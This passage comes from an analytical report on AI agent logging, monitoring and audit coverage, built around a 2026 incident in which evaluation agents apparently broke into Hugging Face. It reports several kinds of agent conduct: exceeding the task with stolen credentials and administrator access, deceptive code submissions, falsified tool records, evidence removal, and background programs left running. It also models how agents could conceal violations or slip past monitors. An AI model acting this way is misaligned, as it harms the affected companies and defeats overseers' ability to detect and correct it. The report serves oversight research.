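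The same event can also look different in a server's log and in a transcript. OpenAI's timeline puts the first message-board write after its rebuild of Artifactory at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00, and say that the agent that posted it had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create folders there, and had made several as tests. The 16:01 write was probably one of those tests, but the server could record only that somebody had created a folder.

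### Resets and runs cut short

The sandboxes sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its posts stayed on the board. The two sampled messages that were sent during an erased period came from the same agent. In its later reasoning, the agent mentions finding messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues used a separate method to estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%. They consider this too high, but OpenAI removed their reasons from the published report, so outside readers can't check the adjustment. The lower figure does fit the message sample, in which 2 of 100 messages fell in an erased period.

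An average loss of 3% to 4% probably understates the loss at the most important moments, because the resets came in waves. Two large waves occurred late on 10 July and early on 11 July, just before and around the time an agent first got data out of a Hugging Face server.

Some transcripts also end before the run does. Three of the sampled messages were written 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their writers' transcripts ended. The last came from a background program that the agent had started. It is unclear from the surviving records whether the agent was still running and the rest of its transcript is missing, or whether it had finished and left the program running.

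At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all those the analysis had identified as main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended those runs, but they don't know what, and they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. In a log, a stopped run looks much like a truncated record. A harness could write a final record giving the reason for stopping, so that a transcript without one would be visibly incomplete.

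Over 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of tool calls, all at a small scale as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two statements conflict unless those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI handed over.

### Handing the analysis to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could read 1,300 of them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This AI use cost roughly $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check in full.

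When the team did check, it found serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review that summary, suggested that the summary had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

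GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught a lie. The same model searched for the writers of the 100 sampled messages, so the 93% figure depends on its matches being correct. False matches are less likely for long, unusual messages, because an investigator can compare the exact text with the command that posted it. The report does not give an error rate for the matches.

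Hugging Face also used AI agents on its log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without the filters.

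The two investigations therefore used different models on different records, so their agreement on the outline of the attack is more convincing than agreement between two readings by one model. The investigations are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. Their accounts also differ in places. For example, OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in a find on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe two working ones.

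### What shared credentials did to attribution

OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for Artifactory so that they could install packages, so account names in the access log did not distinguish one agent from another. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after an earlier break-in. But agents could still reach parts of Artifactory without logging in, and those requests had no account name to help identify which agent made them.

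Investigators had to fall back on the names agents gave themselves on the board, although any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

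Wijk and colleagues were unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that had posted it, which settled the question for most names. A separate account for each agent would have settled it from the start, even for runs whose transcripts were missing.

Stolen credentials caused a similar problem at Hugging Face. The OpenAI report describes agents using tokens belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users, and later credentials from Hugging Face's production systems. The agents posted these on the board, where other agents picked them up. An entry in Hugging Face's log names the credential's owner, so it could name a user who had nothing to do with the attack or one of the company's machines. To learn who had used the credential, an investigator would have to find the run that made the request, and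 several runs might have held the same credential at the time.

It was even harder to trace who had authorized the work. ExploitGym instructed each agent to use only one particular flaw. Once agents reached the board, they also received assignments from other agents, which passed parts of them on. In 9 of the 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues sampled, the agent had received work that traced back to the single coordinator mentioned above. A provenance graph of such a run would show an unbroken chain of requests, but the chain would end at an agent that had no authority to give orders.

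Some links crossed from one evaluation to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to exchange messages. A trace of the later run would not include what happened the week before, and only the stored files connect the two.

### How two companies found that they had one incident

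When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had recorded thousands of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

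Investigators connected the two breaches through values that appeared in both companies' records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them revoked. Willison (2026), summarising OpenAI's conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that Hugging Face replied that the credentials were already revoked, and that OpenAI realised the two breaches were the same. OpenAI's written report is more cautious. It says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which made a common cause possible, and that two further matches supported it.

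| What matched | Where OpenAI had it | Where Hugging Face had it | How else it could have matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Files that its agents had stored | Credentials it had replaced after the attack | A second intruder obtained the same credentials |
| A hostname | Its own Artifactory server | Its investigation of the attack | Somebody sent traffic through OpenAI's server or planted its name |
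| An account on an outside service | The place where its agents stored files | Its investigation of the attack | A second intruder used the same exposed account |

It is hard to believe that the companies were looking at separate attacks, because all three matches would have to be coincidences. Any one match could be. For example, agents in this incident found several leaked credentials on public web pages, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI's transcripts later confirmed directly that the attacks were connected.

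No trace identifier passed between the two companies, and an attacker would have had no reason to send one. The match was possible only because both companies had kept exact values, rather than just a note that "a credential" was involved. It also required someone to ask. Hugging Face had OpenAI's hostname in its investigation, and OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, but the comparison took place only after OpenAI came across the credentials.

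Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the Hugging Face replay leaves out or disguises live credentials and hostnames, and OpenAI calls the outside service "Organization 1". Both had good reasons, since publishing a working credential would invite another attack. They could have published hashes of long random credentials instead, which would let a third party confirm that two values match without learning what they are.

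The match established only that agents from OpenAI's evaluations were responsible. Identifying the run and the step took another month of work with the transcripts and the board.

### Signals that came earlier and cases that nobody reports

OpenAI's report describes three shorter episodes that led up to the attack. In each, the records were good enough for someone to notice a problem.

In May, agents first used Artifactory to leave requests for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down.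 The investigation that followed found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the weakness, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The June case especially challenges the expectation that better logs will prevent incidents. An on-call team used the log to trace the activity to the right evaluation as part of its normal work, but the judgement about what the activity meant was wrong. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It has since changed its monitoring and escalation rules.

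The July repair also put part of the record at risk. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, and the old messages were not on it. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no messages from between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI had preserved the old system's storage before the switch, and its timeline goes back to a file that agents wrote on 20 April. If the team had rebuilt the server without keeping the old storage, the history from April to June would have been much harder to recover.

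All of these cases became known through an alert, an outage or a victim. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with an alert about activity that, by OpenAI's account, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the hostname to OpenAI, but the published reports don't show that it had done so by 20 July.

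Published accounts of even famous incidents leave things out. On 25 September, a month after the two main reports, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described what it called a large number of previously unknown behaviours, using only traces that agents had left in public. The behaviours included attempts to remove evidence of their work and ignoring a warning from Hugging Face. The companies may have had records of these events and not published them, so the findings show a gap in the reports but not necessarily in the logs.

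Incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm that no one detects, and they probably make logs look more complete than they are, because people are more likely to notice well-recorded incidents. Suppose the log holds 90% of the relevant records in 50 incidents and 30% in another 50. If people notice and report 40 of the well-recorded incidents and 10 of the poorly recorded ones, the logs in published reports will be 78% complete on average, while the true average is 60%.

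The same caution applies to the figure of a bit over 90% from the Hugging Face case. The agents had written tens of thousands of messages to a server that kept them, which gave investigators a second record that most incidents won't have. OpenAI also supplied more data twice when the first sets proved too small. With only the transcripts from the first two visits, coverage of the attack would have stayed at about 30%, and without those messages nobody outside OpenAI could have measured that coverage.

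## What monitoring, audits and legal logging duties can rest on incomplete logs

How much a gap in a log matters depends on what people use the log for. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could go back to OpenAI for more transcripts, but a monitor that reviews agents while they work has to rely on the records available at the time. An auditor who finds nothing wrong may never learn that part of the log is missing.

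### Three uses of a log

| Use | Question | What the log needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Is an agent doing harm now? | Prompt records of nearly every action, with enough content to recognise harm | A long history |
| Periodic audit | How often do agents break a rule? | A known coverage rate and a list of all runs to sample from | Full detail on runs outside the sample |
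| Investigation | What caused this effect, and on whose authority? | Every link on one path, exact content, and records that last until somebody asks | Records of unrelated runs |

A monitor can check actions one at a time without causal links, but many harms consist of several steps that each look ordinary. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, therefore treats a sequence of actions as the unit of harm. In the storage incident, listing old files, queueing a job and deleting a file were each normal clean-up work.

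Some monitors add up evidence over a whole trace. The system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flags a trace if it rates one action as malicious or three as suspicious. If a run contains exactly three suspicious actions and each record independently has a 90% chance of surviving, all three survive only about 73% of the time. A broken link between records can do more damage than a lost record. If a job queue splits the run into two traces, with two suspicious actions in one and one in the other, neither trace reaches three, even if every record survives.

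Joining the traces helps only if someone has all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, points out that planning and discussion are spread across many agents' contexts, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, even when every log is readable.

Much of what AI companies call monitoring happens after agents have acted. In offline monitoring, a second model reviews transcripts of past actions, and people check what it flags (GovAI, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*). A late record can still support an audit, but it can't help anyone stop the action. Even a quick alert leaves time for harm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another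 two and a half hours.

An investigation can wait for late records, but it needs much more detail. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public advisories described the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell which is correct.

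According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to have complete transcripts or the means to reconstruct the environment. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Some of this access could make up for missing records. For example, an engineer may remember why a run stopped.

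### What missing runs do to a monitor's catch rate

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the misconduct in the records it reads. It catches nothing in runs that left no record, so

overall catch rate = share of harmful runs recorded × catch rate on recorded runs

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of the harmful runs that are logged, and the log covers 90% of all runs. If harmful runs are as likely to be logged as any others, the monitor catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. If only half of the harmful runs are logged, it catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Overall coverage can be 90% in both cases because harmful runs are usually a small part of the total, so an operator who measures only average coverage can't tell which case applies.

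A monitor can also skip records that exist, with the same effect as if they were missing. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks at OpenAI testing its monitoring as it stood on 21 July. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimates. Between 75% and 94% of agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from internal agents running on Codex, the company's coding tool. But the monitor skipped the moments when an agent compacted its memory, which left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. About 0.992 × 0.9 = 89% of internal Codex traffic was therefore monitored in that period.

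The unread tenth was probably skewed toward long runs, because that is mostly where agents compact their memory. Reviews also began only after an agent had stopped and returned to its user, so an agent could have avoided review for as long as it kept working. The evaluators could not check whether any agent had done so. OpenAI's staff had found the compaction problem before the review and fixed it while the review was under way.

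Some misconduct also gets through after the monitor flags it. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. If a monitor reads 90% of harmful runs and flags 80% of those, filters pass on 75% of the flags, and reviewers act on 90% of what they receive, the process stops about 49% of misconduct. GovAI asks companies to report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. With these figures, an outsider could make the same kind of estimate for a real company.

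### What an audit can conclude from finding nothing

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen recorded runs and finds no misconduct. If a share p of recorded runs involved misconduct, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of recorded runs that involve misconduct.

The bound for all runs is much weaker. If 10% of runs left no record and the auditor assumes nothing about them, every one of them could have involved misconduct:

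0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%

Reading more records barely lowers the bound for all runs. With 10,000 clean runs, the bound for recorded runs falls to 0.03%, but the bound for all runs is still just over 10%. Raising coverage to 99% and reading only the original 1,000 records would lower it to 1.3%.

The auditor can get a tighter bound by assuming that missing runs are at most ten times as likely to involve misconduct as recorded runs. The bound is then 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.6%. Because this result depends mostly on the assumption, the auditor should have evidence for it, such as a sample of unrecorded runs found through a file server's log. All of these figures assume that the auditor recognises misconduct every time. An auditor who recognises it 80% of the time could claim only a bound of 0.37% for recorded runs, instead of 0.3%.

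A log with gaps can still prove that an agent broke a rule. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. One email had a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval in the authorization server's log. That email contradicts the claim, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would have to show that the log captured every such email and that each one had an approval. For another email, the server's log had been lost in a storage migration, so the auditor could not reach a verdict on it.

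Even the contradiction depends on one complete record, the server's log. The violation in Zhao's example is a missing approval, and the absence of an approval from the log proves that none was given only if the log has no gaps for the period in which a person could have given one.

### When agents try to conceal what they do

The calculations so far assume that gaps in the logs are accidental. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that creates them on purpose. The agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action and decides how much effort to put into concealment, for example by rewriting a command history or moving a step to a less closely logged part of the system. The provider commits in advance to choosing audits at random, with probabilities the agent knows, and sets the penalties in the agent's training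 objective.

In a simplified version, an agent gains nothing extra from authorized work and 10 points from a violation, but it loses 100 points if the violation is detected. Concealing a violation lowers the chance that an audit detects it from 90% to 20%, but the agent loses 4 points by doing so. If the provider audits a fraction *a* of runs, the agent gains on average 10 − 90*a* points from an open violation and 6 − 20*a* from a concealed one.

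| Share of runs audited | Value of open violation | Value of concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 5.0 | Violate openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 4.0 | Conceal | 2.0% |
| 20% | −8.0 | 2.0 | Conceal | 4.0% |
| 35% | −21.5 | −1.0 | Follow the rules | No violation |

Auditing 10% of runs instead of 5% more than halves the chance of catching this agent, because concealment becomes worthwhile. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing raises concealment among agents that continue to violate, and show when those agents are caught less often. An operator who saw fewer violations after expanding audits could therefore wrongly conclude that agents were behaving better when they were concealing more.

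To deter the agent, audits have to be frequent enough at every level of concealment it could choose:

audit share ≥ (gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit detects it × penalty)

In the example, concealed violations determine the required audit rate, which is 6 / (0.2 × 100) = 30%. Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers it to 3%. A human employee's penalty is limited by what the person can pay or would accept. A provider that writes an agent's training objective can set a much larger penalty, so rare audits could be enough.

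This works only if evidence survives. If the agent can give up 4 points to erase all the evidence, the chance of detection is zero, and a violation nets it 6 points whatever the penalty or the number of audits. The provider then has to make the agent lose more points by erasing evidence or gain fewer from a violation. Giving the agent 7 points for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible would reduce its gain from a violation to 3, which is less than the 4 it would lose by erasing the evidence.

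A tool that keeps no log gives an agent the same opportunity without any tampering, if the agent knows about the gap. An accidental gap that no agent knows about would still lower an audit's catch rate, but agents would not be tempted to exploit it.

The agent must also be unable to learn which runs the provider will audit. If the agent in the example can give up 2 points to find out, it can violate only in unaudited runs and gain an average of 10 × (1 − a) − 2 points. This gain stays positive until the provider audits 80% of runs, however large the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this strategy.

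Gans and Holden apply the model to the July attack and identify two problems. Agents expected to lose at most the credit for a task they couldn't solve anyway, and the scoring method was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. Gans and Holden conclude that a lack of durable evidence was not the problem, because the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed.

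Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. Its weakest assumption for present systems is probably that a penalty in training changes an agent's behavior by the intended amount. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how the agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealment if it uses the provider's own computers.

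The part of the model about evidence depends less on trusting training. Rein writes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. But Rein also recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input and treating the software that records and displays them as security-critical, and protecting it accordingly. An agent that could edit its own transcript would weaken live monitoring, audits and investigations.

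### Monitoring at OpenAI since July 2026

Before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion and had covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. These figures provide little information about the cybersecurity evaluations in which the attack began, because the monitoring did not focus on research workloads.

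OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. It has also begun adding sensors on the host machines and a common baseline of network and account monitoring. These could provide the independent second count of events needed to estimate coverage.

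OpenAI also changed its response rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure in June, when staff traced an alert to the right evaluation and let it continue. The notification target only starts once a monitor flags the activity, so it doesn't limit how long an action can go unnoticed.

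OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly on the message board, but it is a test on a known case. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The company tests these on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, among other methods. Tests on recorded incidents can measure how well the layers read the log, but not what the log omits, because they only include incidents that left a record.

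### When the reasoning is not in the text

Much of this monitoring relies on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Taylor (2026) calls this text the most informative signal that monitors currently have, but expects it to become less reliable. Taylor's report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Loss of Oversight*, is based on interviews with 25 experts.

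By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests that several of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One result, described in Neely's *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (2026), is that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. A model that can do this could also plan several steps of a task without leaving the plan in its transcript.

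No harness can log reasoning that never becomes text. A transcript could therefore include every prompt, reply and tool call and still not show why the agent acted. The earlier gaps in a record's content came from settings an operator could change, but this one comes from the model.

Monitors can fall back on actions alone, which Taylor describes as a floor for oversight that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. The action alone reveals the harm when an agent copies a password file to an outside server, but not when it deletes a contract during a clean-up. As agents' reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will depend more on complete records of actions, including each action's arguments and what the agent had read beforehand.

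The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a complete log. Neely also relays OpenAI's finding, published on 3 December, that it had caught models in audits fabricating replacement records without telling the user. If a fabricated record is stored with real ones, counting the records would not reveal that any are missing.

### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act has three main provisions on logs, all for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a company's storage would usually fall outside both groups.

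| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for the same minimum period |

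Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. None of these duties applies yet. Zhao writes that, after this year's postponement, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Under Article 12, the recorded events should be useful for identifying risks and substantial modifications, following the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It sets no minimum share of events that a log must contain and doesn't mention causal links between records. A provider could therefore argue that a system meets Article 12's logging requirement even if the parent field is empty on every queued job.

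The words "under its control" limit the duty further when agents work across companies. If a deployer's coordinator assigns a task to another firm's agent, the deployer must keep its own record of the request but not the other agent's log, which it may never receive.

Technical standards add detail, mostly in drafts. Zhao compared those available in September 2026:

- A draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields. They include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.
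- Guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation, does ask for those arguments.
- A draft on documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

The IETF draft also distinguishes a confirmation in an agent's interface from an authorization, which has to come from the authorization server. This distinction would help an investigator establish on whose authority an agent acted. But the draft's requirements apply only to software that claims to follow it, and they create no legal duty.

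Zhao's comparison identifies no minimum level of completeness in any of these documents, and the tracing conventions and agent protocols described earlier make most of the relevant fields optional. Making logs tamper-evident doesn't make them complete, because a signature protects only what a program wrote. Zhao proposes comparing the log with an independent record kept at a point every relevant action must pass through, and checking each for entries missing from the other. For emails, the mail gateway could keep that record. A future standard could require operators to publish the result of such a test for each type of action, which would be more informative than a single percentage for the whole system.

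### How long the evidence lasts

Ezell and colleagues list what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. Model providers already store some of it by default, but their rules on model inputs and outputs don't cover the whole list:

| What to keep | Would a copy of the model's inputs and outputs include it? |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, user prompts, outside text the model read, and its replies | Yes |
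| Inputs and outputs of the harness's filters and other components | Only what passed through the model |
| Model version, random seed and other settings | Not necessarily |
| Records of changes to the model and the harness | No |
| The state of a tool before, during and after use | Only what the tool reported to the model |

Storage periods were also short. In August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If an operator with such an agreement doesn't keep its own copy, none will exist.

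Keeping logs for 30 days is too short when the cause of an incident takes months to discover. OpenAI's timeline of the events behind the July attack starts with a file that an agent wrote on 20 April, and the company didn't connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. With a 30-day limit on its internal logs, OpenAI would by then have lost everything from before 20 June. The AI Act's six-month retention period would have been long enough in that case, but not for an agent that acts on a note it saved a year earlier.

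Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if somebody needs to investigate. They also recommend a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. An extension depends on somebody noticing the harm before the logs expire, so the length of the initial period matters most for harms that take longer to notice.

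### The case against logging everything

A complete log of an agent that reads a mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to have an AI company or an employer store them. It may also contain passwords and access tokens, because agents pass these to tools as arguments. Anyone who breaks into the log can use them to get into the systems the agents used. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with leaked credentials, and a central store of transcripts would be an obvious place to look for more.

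Storing a harness log is affordable, though storing system calls sometimes isn't. Reading the log is expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators of the July attack had OpenAI raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Their bill was roughly $400,000 for about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, a company with 10,000 runs a day would pay $3 million a day to examine every run as closely.

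Monitoring that uses fewer tokens moves the bottleneck to the people who review its alarms. *Efficient Auditing* cut its monitor's token use by more than 80% in two simulated multi-agent systems, mostly by not sending harmless traces for a full audit. But a tuned version with one flagging criterion removed still raised false alarms on 4.4% of harmless traces and caught 63.0% of harmful ones. At 10,000 harmless runs a day, that is 440 false alarms, or 73 hours of work if each takes ten minutes. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds a similar problem in an economic model of regulators, where more AI detection can produce congestion instead of deterrence when human reviewers are scarce.

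These are good reasons to limit what an operator reads and who can read it, but weaker reasons not to record, since an investigator may need one transcript out of a million that nobody has opened. Privacy is the strongest objection to recording, because even an unread log can leak.

One compromise is to keep complete logs only for consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A Fortune (2026) article on shopping agents describes how this could work. The agent's provider keeps the user's original request, converts it into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", has the user approve them, and signs a record that links the account, the agent and the task. If the agent buys something anyway, an investigator can check whether the limits misstated the request or the agent ignored them.

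The harness can't predict which ordinary steps will lead to a consequential one. Sub-agent B read the misleading file listing before anyone had queued a deletion. A short local buffer, like the one used in retroactive sampling, could solve this. Each machine would hold full records for a few hours, and a consequential action would trigger permanent storage of the records of every step that led to it. The buffer would have to hold records for longer than jobs wait in the slowest queue, and each job would have to carry its context so that the software can find the right records. Most private material would be deleted within hours without leaving the machine.

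An operator can protect what remains by encrypting the contents, removing passwords before writing the log, and giving investigators access only for a stated incident. But removing a credential entirely would have prevented the match that connected OpenAI's breach with Hugging Face's, so replacing it with its hash is better than leaving a blank. Restricting access also means that fewer people can check the operator's account of what happened.

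### Refusing an action that cannot be recorded

For the most consequential actions, the operator can require the tool to write the intended action to permanent storage first, and not to act if the write fails. The tool could also reject any request that names no agent run or user. In the storage incident, a file tool with this rule would have rejected the worker's job, and the contract would have survived. The rule has to be in the tool because the worker never went through the harness.

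The cost is that the tool now stops whenever the log does. If their failures are independent,

availability with the rule = availability of the tool × availability of the log

A tool that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year. If its log is equally reliable, both work 99.8% of the time, and at least one is down for about 17.5 hours a year. If the log works only 99% of the time, that rises to about 96 hours. Two independent logs that each work 99.9% of the time would both be down for about 32 seconds a year, but logs on the same network or with the same administrator may well fail together.

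Applying the rule only to consequential actions lets agents keep reading, searching and drafting during an outage, though it doesn't shorten the outage. Most clean-up jobs can wait an hour, but a payment with a deadline may not be able to. An overloaded log would also block the most actions when agents are busiest. An agent or attacker that disabled the log could halt a company's business, but if agents were allowed to act without the log, the same attack would let them act unseen.

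Even with this rule, a tool can still crash between recording an intention and recording the result. The rule should also have exceptions. Stopping a runaway agent or revoking a stolen credential should go ahead even when the central log is down, and the tool should keep a local record to upload later.
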